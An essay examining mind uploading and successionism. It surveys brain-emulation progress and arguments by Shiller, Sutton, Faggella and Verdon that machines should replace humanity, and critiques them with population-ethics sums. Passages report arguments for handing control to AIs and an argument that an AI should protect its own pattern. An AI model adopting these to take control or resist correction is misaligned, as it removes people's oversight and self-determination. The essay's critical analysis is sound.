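Chalmers predicts that partial uploading would convince most people that consciousness survives the process, since their uploaded friends would behave normally. He is probably right about how people would react. But the friends would behave in exactly the same way if they were no longer conscious, so their behaviour could not show whether they still were.

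### Why people might want to become machines

The simplest motive for uploading is to escape death. An uploaded person could store copies in many places and, after an accident, would lose only the memories formed since the last backup. But if the original body survived the scan, the original person would still grow old and die, and might take little comfort in knowing that the upload was well.

Moravec wrote more about enhancement. In his scenario, the new computer has a speed control, and turning it up a thousandfold would make a month feel like more than 80 years. He expected people would then have to enlarge their memories and change how easily they get bored.

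He also did not want to be left behind. He expected machines to overtake people in everything, and thought a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it "staring stupidly" at machines that had to explain their discoveries in baby talk. Chalmers thinks that matching the speed of machines will probably mean giving up the biological brain altogether. The wish to keep up depends on what others do, whereas someone who fears death has a reason to upload even if nobody else does. Each person who speeds up gives the rest another reason to follow. The clerk in the first section's table, for example, takes implants because his colleagues do.

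### Who approves of uploading

Surveys are better evidence of what kind of person approves of uploading than of how many people would do it. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,007 people. Those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their existence mattered were the least likely to morally approve of uploading. They may feel less need for another escape from death, or doubt that a soul would move to a computer.

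In earlier studies with 952 participants, members of the same research group found that people who were anxious about death were more accepting of mind upload, which fits the simplest motive. Science fiction fans were also more accepting, while people who cared about purity were less so. PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* reports that approval was also higher among people with utilitarian views, who judge actions by the total good they do, and among people more willing to manipulate others.

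Moral approval of uploading differs from willingness to undergo it. Someone might think it acceptable for others but refuse it themselves, or disapprove of it until they received a terminal diagnosis.

### How far brain emulation has got

A computer could imitate someone without containing their mind. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it only reproduces the brain's outputs, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes. A chatbot trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. Moravec's 1986 article suggested that a person could wear a computer for years while it learned to mimic them, and that it could take over their life when they died. By this definition, that computer would also be only a simulation.

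The largest complete wiring map of a nervous system is of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that it contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 520,000 times as many neurons. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that the fly map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI tracing the cells. The largest human sample mapped at this level of detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

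The cost of mapping a brain is falling quickly. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate for a mouse brain of $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging, at least for small samples. If that held for the whole mouse brain, the total would be roughly half a billion dollars.

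A wiring map alone is not enough to reproduce a working brain. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that it gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each neuron. Researchers could fill some of these gaps by recording a living brain, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Supercomputers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and without any real person's wiring.

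In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attracted millions of views with a virtual fly that walked to food, groomed itself and ate. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model with about 140,000 simplified neurons, connected to a simulated body. After the company's chief executive seemed to confirm that it had uploaded a fly, Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that the brain model only switched on movement routines in the body model. Even random signals could have produced something that looked like a fly. Eon Systems acknowledges that its staff chose the links between brain and body somewhat arbitrarily, and that learning, hunger and other internal states are largely missing. The model also lacked any particular fly's memories, which an upload would need.

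Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away. Gradual uploading, the kind Chalmers trusts most, may take longer to develop than the destructive kind he fears. Current mapping methods use a machine to cut a dead brain into thin slices, whereas the surgeon in Moravec's gradual procedure has to record every relevant signal in a living brain. The first people able to upload may therefore only have access to a method that destroys the brain.

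### Whether an uploaded population would still be us

If everyone uploaded and left no biological children, *Homo sapiens* would end. The forum post *A gentle apocalypse* treats this as one of several ways for humanity to die out and leave a "child" behind, no better or worse than people fading away while AI runs the economy. But a child is a new person, while people who upload expect to wake up as themselves, and if they are right, the species would end without anyone dying.

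The most important question is whether uploads are conscious. If they aren't, everyone has died, even though the machines will still report that the procedure worked. If uploads are conscious but people are organisms, everyone has still died, leaving behind billions of new people with their memories. The population has continued in the sense that those who uploaded cared about only if survival depends on the mind, or if Parfit is right that identity doesn't matter. Gradual replacement has the best claim to be continuation. If people instead make copies and then die of old age, the copies look more like heirs, even if everyone wanted them.

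People might also survive being uploaded but be replaced later. Moravec expected uploads to exchange memories and skills until each person remembered mostly other people's experiences. Chalmers thinks someone can survive even a complete overhaul of their mind if it happens gradually and each stage is continuous enough with the last. But after enough exchanges, little of the original person's memory or character might remain in any one mind. A person could want each exchange even if they would have refused the final result at the start.

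## The moral argument for machine successors

Successionism is the view that it would be good for machines with no human past to replace humanity, or that people should accept this replacement. Such machines would not continue anyone's life, so the case for them cannot rest on the hope of living on that would lead someone to upload their mind. The best-known arguments for successionism appeal instead to the welfare of future generations, the history of the universe, the value of consciousness and the physics of heat.

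### Shiller's Artificial Replacement Thesis

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives the most careful version. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out the traits that make human lives worse.
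3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would do more good supporting artificial creatures than supporting people.
5. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost to people already alive would be small.

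Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and spend the resources on them.

He mostly takes the first two premises for granted. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy, so people age, want things they can't have, act against their own interests and treat each other cruelly. An engineer starting from nothing could leave all of this out.

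He imagines a gentle extinction, without force or suicide. Each generation would have artificial children instead of human ones, or would be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He does not insist that anyone has a duty to take part. He allows that people may have a right to natural children and that continuing the human species might not be wrong, but he thinks letting it end would be the decent thing to do. In a footnote, he finds it about equally plausible that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

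Some readers will take the footnote as a sign that the argument went wrong earlier. Shiller accepts that a sceptic can read the whole paper as a reductio, an argument that discredits its premises by showing where they lead, but then the sceptic should say which premise is false.

### Duties to future generations

Shiller's third premise is the main moral claim in his argument. He defends it by comparing it with most people's belief that it would be wrong to accept a small gain now in exchange for a far greater loss in the future.

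Suppose people two centuries from now will have a welfare of 30 out of 100 if a country keeps burning coal, and 50 if it stops. A change this large affects who meets whom and when they conceive their children, so the two futures would eventually contain entirely different people. Nobody in the coal future could complain that the policy had made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think the country should stop, so the wrong seems to lie in choosing the worse future rather than in harming anyone in particular. Shiller then asks why the same reasoning shouldn't give people a reason to raise the welfare of future generations above what it would otherwise have been.

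One objection is that harming people is worse than failing to help them. Shiller replies that this distinction is hard to apply when no particular person's welfare goes up or down. He adds that almost every large policy has some bad effects in the distant future, so anyone who counted only the harms would have to oppose nearly all of them. The second point shows that benefits must count for something, but not that they count as much as harms, since someone could give harms double weight and still approve of most good policies.

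Shiller also appeals to Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, the principle seems to imply that parents should choose the artificial child. But parents who choose between embryos still have a child of their own, which is much of what they wanted.

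### Ten billion people or a trillion digital minds

How good a replacement would be depends partly on how one adds up lives. Suppose that each life has a welfare score, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for the one living it. A world could contain 10 billion people at 50, or a trillion digital minds at 5. The totals are

10 billion × 50 = 500 billion, and 1 trillion × 5 = 5 trillion.

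| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people at 50 | 500 billion | 50 |
| 1 trillion digital minds at 5 | 5 trillion | 5 |
| Both together | 5.5 trillion | About 5.4 |
| 10 billion digital minds at 90 | 900 billion | 90 |

A total view ranks populations by the sum of their welfare. On this view, the trillion digital minds are better than the people because their total welfare is ten times as great, although each has only a tenth of a person's welfare. Derek Parfit used the term "repugnant conclusion" for the more extreme claim that, for any number of excellent lives, some far larger number of lives barely worth living would be better.

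On an average view, the people are better. But this view also has the odd implication that adding a trillion mildly contented minds to the world would be a disaster, even if nobody already living lost anything.

A person-affecting view counts only benefits and harms to particular people, so it implies that nobody gains from replacing humans with digital minds. The digital minds would have missed nothing if they had never existed, and people alive today get nothing in return for having no human grandchildren. A problem with this view is that it also implies there is nothing wrong with burning the coal. Shiller mentions that one could avoid his conclusion by holding that people owe little to future generations, but he considers that position extreme.

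Rejecting the total view does not answer Shiller's argument, because the creatures he describes would have better lives than people do. They belong in the last row of the table, where both total and average welfare are higher than in the human population.

The trillion digital minds might also be copies of a single mind, and it is unclear how many times to count them. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) compares deleting 999 of a thousand identical AIs to closing browser tabs. It argues that an AI has reason to protect its pattern rather than each copy, just as *Hamlet* would survive if all but one of its copies were shredded. If identical copies counted as one mind, a trillion of them at welfare 5 would have a total welfare of 5. But a trillion identical headaches seem much worse than one.

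### Whether human flaws are worth keeping

A life without weakness or failure might be shallow. Shiller agrees that overcoming obstacles makes lives better, but thinks humans are very unlikely to have just the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that paying off debts will mean more to them. If some obstacles are valuable, the designers of artificial creatures could include those and leave out others, such as cancer.

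This is a good reply as long as the designers know what makes a life go well. They may be tempted to optimise whatever they can measure, but outscoring people on every test would not in itself mean a machine had a better life than anyone. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects that even calling AI "superhuman" implicitly erases what is most important about being human.

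People could instead try to improve themselves, as transhumanists hope to. Shiller expects this to be harder, because human bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair and personality depends on complex interactions between genes and environment. Even perfected humans would need food and a lot of space.

A further objection is that humans add to the variety of the world, and deserve protection for the same reason as gorillas and blue whales. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than people do, and that humans have been terrible for natural variety. Although he is arguing for extinction, he concedes that keeping a token number of people in small communities would be consistent with the spirit of his proposal.

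### Sutton's ages of the universe

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, thinks succession will happen whether or not anyone argues for it. He gave four reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. The successors could be AIs or people augmented by AI.

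Patel accepted all four claims, but at least two are open to doubt. Countries can restrict one technology without agreeing on how to run the world. And intelligence is only loosely linked to power among humans, since the most intelligent people are seldom in charge. People might build highly intelligent systems that do not seek power, though systems that did seek it would presumably end up with more of it.

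Believing that something is inevitable can also help bring it about. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who expected humanity to lose control permanently. He did not want this but saw no alternative, and he seems to have acquiesced much as Samuel Butler did in 1863. Teslo objects that even optimistic visions of such a future leave little room for human self-determination.

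Sutton also says, in his talk *The future of AI*, that people should embrace the arrival of designed beings "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In his history of the universe, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Plants and animals, including humans, are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work, as parents do when they have a child. The makers of a designed mind, by contrast, understand it and can change it, and the mind can go on to design others.

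Today's AI fits this scheme badly. Developers train large models on enormous amounts of data and don't understand in detail how the trained models work, so they are in much the same position as parents.

Sutton thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and take pride in them, or to be horrified by them. Patel replied that kinship offers little reassurance, since the Nazis were human and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand over power to them. He added that parents at least try to give their children good values. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but agreed that change should be voluntary. It is hard to see how a succession could be both voluntary and inevitable, since some people will certainly refuse.

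His confidence about the result varies. NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he called it an "unalloyed good", but he told Patel that some possible outcomes were bad. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said the light of humanity could go on "without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, called this attitude playing dice with humanity's future.

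### Faggella's flame

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, bases his case for machine successors on consciousness. On his podcast, in episodes such as *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, he asks what would make an AI a "worthy successor". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports his view that consciousness may be extremely rare and that perhaps nothing else matters as much. He compares it to a flame and humans to the torch that carries it today, and says there could be better torches. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of bliss and value that humans can't imagine, he thinks people should let it.

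Shapiro, who used to hold a similar view, understands Faggella to mean that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside (*AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, 2026). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts Faggella among the successionists who explicitly oppose the torment and destruction of humans but are open to their replacement.

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, objects that value is always value to someone, that humans are valuable to themselves, and that no cosmic judge is comparing them with their possible successors. This objection works against anyone who wants people to give way for the universe's sake. It is weaker against Faggella's point about experience, because a conscious machine would also be someone, and its life could be valuable to it.

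The flame metaphor creates more problems for the argument. A torch can light another torch without going out, so even if AI should carry consciousness to the stars, it doesn't follow that humans should stop carrying it on Earth. People also don't exist to keep a quantity of consciousness going, the way a torch exists to hold a flame. A mother who loves her son doesn't love him as a container for experiences that could be replaced by a better one.

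### Verdon's appeal to entropy

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which aims to speed up technological progress. He and a pseudonymous co-author set out its basis in physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). They start from dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis associated with the physicist Jeremy England that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy, or disorder. They argue that life does this well, and does more of it by replicating. Intelligence helps life find energy, and markets direct resources towards whatever finds more. They conclude that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations, and that people should follow its "will". They also argue that intelligence will have to leave biology behind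 to reach most free energy, because it lies beyond the solar system.

The authors base the principle on a real result in physics. In a simple form, it says that

P(process) / P(reverse) = exp(ΔS/k),

where ΔS is the entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. If a tiny process produces 10 units of k, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as its exact reversal. For anything large enough to see, the ratio is astronomical, which is why broken eggs never reassemble.

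But the formula only compares an event with the same event running backwards, so it can't be used to compare a civilisation of machines with one of people, or even a clever civilisation with a stupid one. Burning down a library, for example, uses up free energy much faster than reading in it does. An accelerationist can reply that readers may eventually learn to use the energy of whole stars. That might be true, but it is a forecast about technology and doesn't follow from the formula.

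Even if machines will replace humans, it doesn't follow that anyone should help them do so. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nitrogen and phosphorus to nourish younger organisms. The doctor may be right that her body will nourish them, but that doesn't justify refusing treatment. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that premises only about what happens can't establish what ought to happen. Sutton's argument from four stages and Verdon's from thermodynamics both have this gap. To fill it, either of them would need to add that intelligence, growth or design is good, and defend that claim directly.

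### Whether machines would have moral status

A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. A dog has moral status because things can go well or badly for it, while a chair has none. Many philosophers think moral status requires consciousness, or more narrowly the ability to enjoy and suffer. If machines lack the required capacity, they have no welfare, so a trillion machines assumed to have a welfare of 5 each would instead have a welfare of zero.

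Shiller considers doubt on this point very reasonable, especially doubt that anyone could ever know. David Chalmers's argument about gradually replacing neurons helps less here than with uploading. It suggests that a machine organised like a brain would be conscious, but a designed AI need not be organised like a brain and might behave intelligently for different reasons.

Verdon wants conscious successors, and *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls the accusation that he doesn't care about consciousness false. A central disagreement is over his claim that nobody needs to worry about intelligent "zombies" with no inner life, because conscious minds would outcompete them. Nobody has shown that they would. Consciousness might be a resource-intensive feature that helped primates but is useless to a machine, in which case competition would remove it.

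One way to handle the uncertainty is to multiply the machines' total welfare by p, the probability that they are conscious. The expected total for the trillion digital minds is then 5p trillion, which exceeds the human total of 0.5 trillion whenever p is above 10%. For 10 billion machines with a welfare of 90 each, p has to exceed 500/900, or about 56%. But at p = 11%, someone who strictly maximized expected welfare would replace humanity with the trillion digital minds while thinking it 89% likely that nobody would be left to experience anything. Accepting long odds makes more sense when a bet can be repeated, and humanity could make this one only once.

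There is also a strong reason to wait. Chakrabarti (2025) drafted an open letter asking future AIs to spare humanity, for reasons that don't assume humans are special. An AI that keeps people alive can still change its mind after learning more, whereas reviving them would take a lot of resources, and they would be less likely to trust it. An AI that is not conscious should at least wait until people have built something that is. These reasons apply equally to people considering replacing themselves with machines.

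Machines may turn out to have moral status. People would then owe them decent treatment, and could do terrible wrong by denying it, as they have with animals. But a duty to treat existing machines well would not require people to create more of them, let alone be replaced by them.

### Room for both

In the table, people and machines together have a higher total welfare than machines alone, so even someone who only wants to maximise welfare needs a further reason to remove people. Shiller's reason is that resources are limited. In the worked example, the resources that support one person, whose welfare is 50, could instead support 100 digital minds with a combined welfare of 500.

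But keeping some people would reduce the total only slightly. If 100 million remained, they would take the place of 10 billion digital minds, so the total would lose 50 billion and gain 5 billion. The net loss would be 45 billion out of 5 trillion, or 0.9%. Someone who believes strictly in maximising the total must still object to this loss, but anyone who gives any weight to other considerations can probably accept it.

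Machines would give up much less, even than this, by letting humans survive if they left the Earth. The planet receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and machines need neither air nor soil. If Verdon is right that most free energy is beyond the Earth, his successors have little reason to want the one place where humans can live.

### Harm and consent

Killing people to make room for machines would plainly harm them, and none of the four thinkers proposes it. Even a peaceful end to humanity would be a loss to the people alive at the time. Many people badly want children. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do would seem pointless to them if they knew humanity would end soon after their own deaths. Shiller could answer that artificial descendants would carry on research and music, which might be enough for some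 people. Others would see those descendants as strangers taking over what was theirs.

Ruling out force creates a practical problem for Shiller. Suppose 99% of 10 billion people agreed to have no more children, and the remaining 100 million refused. If they grew as fast as the high-fertility communities in the earlier example about birth rates, they would number 10 billion again within about 400 years, as long as they had the room. Voluntary extinction therefore needs everyone's agreement, including that of any children they have. Otherwise, humanity survives unless someone stops the dissenters from having children. Without force, Shiller's proposal would usually lead to a smaller human population alongside a large artificial one, which is much less shocking than the paper's title.

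### Partiality and speciesism

Many people would refuse to be replaced even by conscious, happy machines. Peter Singer and other philosophers use the word speciesism for giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species, by analogy with racism. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a speciesist for preferring humans to digital life. Shiller similarly attributes reluctance to accept his thesis to the kind of attachment that biases people towards their own sex or race.

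Bernard Williams answered the general charge in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He denied that caring specially about humans requires believing that they matter to the universe. He argued that the universe has no point of view, and that humans matter to humans. Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that things would go better if they removed us. He thought the right response to a human who agreed with them would be to ask which side that person was on.

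Williams's answer leaves many people unsatisfied because a racist could ask the same question. Partiality also has limits. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter rather than on a more talented child next door, but he may not steal from the neighbours for her. Likewise, people might be entitled to keep their place in the world and still have no right to torment conscious machines. Once such machines existed, they could claim the same right to favour their own kind, and the two sides would need rules they could both accept.

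Even moderate partiality is enough to reverse the sums. Hendrycks proposes that an agent should value outcomes by the sum of c × w, where w is a being's welfare and c is how closely it is connected to the agent. If c is 1 for everyone, this is the total view. Suppose instead that someone gives people a weight of 1 and digital minds a weight of c. They will prefer 10 billion people to the trillion digital minds if

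500 billion > c × 5 trillion,

which means c < 0.1. Against Shiller's happier creatures, any weight below 0.56 will do. In Hendrycks's own version, the weight depends on things such as shared memories and relationships, so an AI that had known someone for decades could matter more to them than a human stranger.

G. A. Cohen gave a different reason for resisting replacement in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He argued that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. Someone who would pull down a cathedral as soon as an architect offered a slightly better one does not really value the cathedral. Shiller looks for a valuable feature that humans have and machines could not, and finds only naturalness, which he dismisses as an arbitrary thing to prize. On Cohen's view, the reason to keep something need not be a feature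 that its replacement lacks. A fair-minded alien could also see why an existing civilisation is worth conserving, so the reason does not depend on being human. Cohen accepted that a large enough gain can outweigh the loss, so his argument makes replacement harder to justify but does not rule it out.

Other writers treat the survival of a recognisably human world as a goal in its own right. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* calls it the most neglected of humanity's obvious long-term goals and says it is what the average person would care about. Shiller would say the average person is biased. Perhaps so, but a partial attachment, such as love for one's family, isn't necessarily a mistake.

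### When a successor might be acceptable

*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, takes a middle position. Alexander can imagine AIs that settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art beyond human understanding and remember people fondly. He can also imagine an unconscious machine that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He thinks whether a future without humans would be a catastrophe depends on which of these it resembles more.

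He would want successors to be conscious, to exist as many distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and to care about things like art, science and philosophy. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to study physics, but music may be an accident of the human brain that ruthless optimisation would remove. He argues that merging with AI would not get around these conditions, because humans would soon be a burden to their machine halves. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing.

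Alexander's remaining condition is that the successors don't take over by force. He expects even Page would side with humans against an alien fleet that came to kill everyone for the Earth's resources, however advanced the aliens were. He also asks whether a Native American would have been racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out their people. He argues that beings that would violate others' rights to life, liberty and property are not as superior as they think. He doubts that AI will meet his conditions by default, so people would have to work for a successor they could be proud of.

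Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, are more reluctant. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that people should prevent their extinction, but they think severe threats such as climate change make successors worth considering. In a reply to another critic, they explain that they are imagining an Earth on which no carbon-based life can survive. Their successors would be silicon machines that people had taught to think and behave in human ways, not uploaded human minds. In a commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler notes that Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had already suggested that replacement could be desirable. Erler argued that concentrating on avoiding extinction would be more helpful. Lavazza and Vilaça replied in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024)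 that this was compatible with their view.

Some opponents of replacement accept a successor only on similar terms, if human extinction is nearly certain anyway. How certain it has to be depends on how dangerous the successor is to build. Let q be the chance that humanity dies out without one, and d the amount by which building one raises that chance. Suppose that the successor takes over only if humans die out, and that its future would be worth a tenth as much as a human one, perhaps because it might not be conscious. Building it is then worthwhile if

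0.1(q + d) > d, or q > 9d.

If building a machine successor adds one percentage point to the risk of human extinction, it is worthwhile once the existing risk exceeds 9%. If it adds ten points, the existing risk must exceed 90%. Insisting that extinction be nearly certain before building a successor therefore makes sense for people who think the project would itself be one of the likelier ways to destroy humanity.

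## Who wants machine successors, and what moves them

Very few people seem to want machines to take humanity's place, though nobody has counted them properly. Most of those who argue for it in public are computer scientists, entrepreneurs or philosophers, and many of them would settle for something milder than human extinction. Pollsters have asked the general public about extinction and fear of AI, but hardly ever about whether they want machines to succeed humans.

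### From Moravec to the Worthy Successor symposium

Successionists still most often compare future machines to our children, as Hans Moravec did. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) quotes Moravec as less alarmed than many people about such machines because he considered them "our progeny", or "ourselves in more potent form". In a 1994 *Scientific American* article, "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", Marvin Minsky answered that they would, but that they would be our children. Much of his article was about replacing worn-out bodies and brains with better parts, so the heirs he described included people who had rebuilt themselves.

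Comparing machine successors to children makes succession sound natural, but it doesn't settle what would happen to humans, the parents in the comparison. Children normally inherit because their parents have died of an unrelated cause.

Larry Page and Elon Musk quarrelled over roughly that question. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that at Musk's birthday party in 2015, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The story comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who recalled it in *Life 3.0*. According to Jacobin, Page also reportedly dismissed attempts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". These accounts are second-hand, so it is hard to know how serious he was. Musk has given the quarrel as one of his reasons for helping to found OpenAI, so Page's remarks may have helped start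 a rival laboratory.

From 2022, Guillaume Verdon's effective accelerationism gave the idea a wider audience. Verdon has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds need not run on living tissue. Vox reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named its thinkers among his "patron saints", and that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put money into Verdon's company. But people can like fast technological progress without wanting a world run by machines. In his manifesto, which Kulveit quotes as a source of ideas for successionism, Andreessen writes that people "will always be the masters of technology", a belief that is incompatible with expecting machines to take over.

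In September 2025 Daniel Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on building a "worthy successor". Sigal Samuel, who had agreed to name only the keynote speakers, wrote in Vox the following May that she met people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella called him brave and told him he was probably in "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Faggella was probably about right that successionism has little support elsewhere.

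### What successionists want to happen to people

Over drinks afterwards, Samuel found that the guests disagreed about what should happen to humans. A biologist hoped to merge people with AI and then let AI direct its own evolution and ours, though he expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

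Neither of them called for humans to disappear, and very few successionists do. Derek Shiller comes closest, and even he would tolerate a few small communities of humans. Richard Sutton's best-known remarks are conditional. He told the Wall Street Journal that if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK" for them to disappear. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Sutton speaks openly and accepts an outcome rather than hoping for it, so the headline of Landymore's article, which describes industry figures "secretly hoping" for the end, fits him badly.

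Whether someone wants human extinction or merely accepts it matters a great deal beforehand, though it would matter little to the people wiped out. Someone who merely accepts extinction has no reason to object if humans turn out to be able to survive.

Others want people and machines to coexist, on very unequal terms. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) describes a compromise that the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have discussed, in which machines with a huge capacity for happiness get 99.99% of resources and humans get the other 0.01%. The essay compares this to keeping humans in a terrarium, though 0.01% of the Sun's output would be about 200,000 times the energy Earth receives now. A more serious worry than the size of the human share is who would enforce the bargain once the machines held everything else.

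Some writers would hand over control without wanting anyone to die. AI Frontiers cites Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher who would pass control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he expects them to answer moral questions better than people do. It also quotes Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, who thinks a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruling the world, which is a low standard, so his view does not commit him to preferring even a kind machine to a parliament.

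Merger is also less gentle than it sounds if only some people can take part, because the biologist's select few would get what they wanted and impose the result on everyone else.

### How few they are, and how much influence they have

Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who knows many people in Silicon Valley, told the Wall Street Journal that the number who think humans should get out of AI's way "is small", but that they hold positions "of great influence". People often repeat this remark, but its claims about the group's size and influence need separate evidence.

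Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be fitter to survive, according to AI Frontiers. He estimates that roughly another 10% would accept it because they think AI will be morally superior. If the groups don't overlap, the total is about 15%. These are his own estimates, not survey results, so they could easily be several times too high or too low.

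People may also be hiding the view. Michael Druggan, an employee of Musk's company xAI, posted accelerationist opinions online and then announced that he no longer worked there because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". Others will have noticed and may keep quiet, so public statements could undercount successionists. But such statements would also be rare if hardly anyone held the view.

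*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, suggests that few prominent people want machines to replace humans. It used language models to break guests' arguments into premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people can correct their mistakes. Yann LeCun thinks the danger is overstated and Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligence, yet both treated human extinction as unacceptable. If many guests had thought extinction acceptable, we would expect more of the disagreement to be about values. However, speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated across all the interviews, so the models had to infer them, and guests who want humans replaced may be reluctant to say so on a popular podcast.

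Some successionists are eminent. Sutton received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025, and Page co-founded Google. But Landymore points out that Sutton doesn't run a big technology company or design its models. The laboratory staff at Faggella's symposium were anonymous, so readers can't tell how senior they were. Carson's presence also shows that not everyone in the room agreed.

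An essay in AI Frontiers tries to trace influence through the friendships, marriages and jobs that link leaders at Anthropic and other companies to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources. These links show only who knows whom, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse human extinction.

None of this shows that a successionist's beliefs have changed what any company builds. Companies have commercial reasons to build the same machines. The beliefs would be more likely to show in a decision such as refusing to delay a release over a danger to people, and outsiders rarely see decisions like that.

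### The reasons advocates give

Sutton's motive sounds like a parent's. He asked the Wall Street Journal whether anyone with a child would want a button that would switch the child off if it did wrong. Faggella wants consciousness to spread, and finds it silly to tie all moral hopes to human chromosomes forever. The researcher at the symposium seemed content that something human would carry on.

An AI Frontiers essay divides successionists into accelerationists, who want more intelligence, complexity and energy use, and utilitarians, who want more well-being. It considers the utilitarians more dangerous because their view looks kind and they can recommend it openly at work. The essay recommends Eigenism, an alternative proposed by Dan Hendrycks, so it has a stake in criticizing both views. The distinction is still useful because it predicts when the two groups would disagree. If researchers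 somehow proved that machines feel nothing, utilitarians would lose every reason to prefer them to people, but someone who valued intelligence for its own sake could still prefer them.

Utilitarian reasoning can also lead people who work to prevent "existential risk" to use the term differently from how the public would understand it. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford until it closed, sometimes distinguished risks to all intelligent life that began on Earth from risks to humans alone. Human extinction would be a disaster under the narrower definition, but if blissful machines filled the galaxy, it would hardly count as a loss under the broader one.

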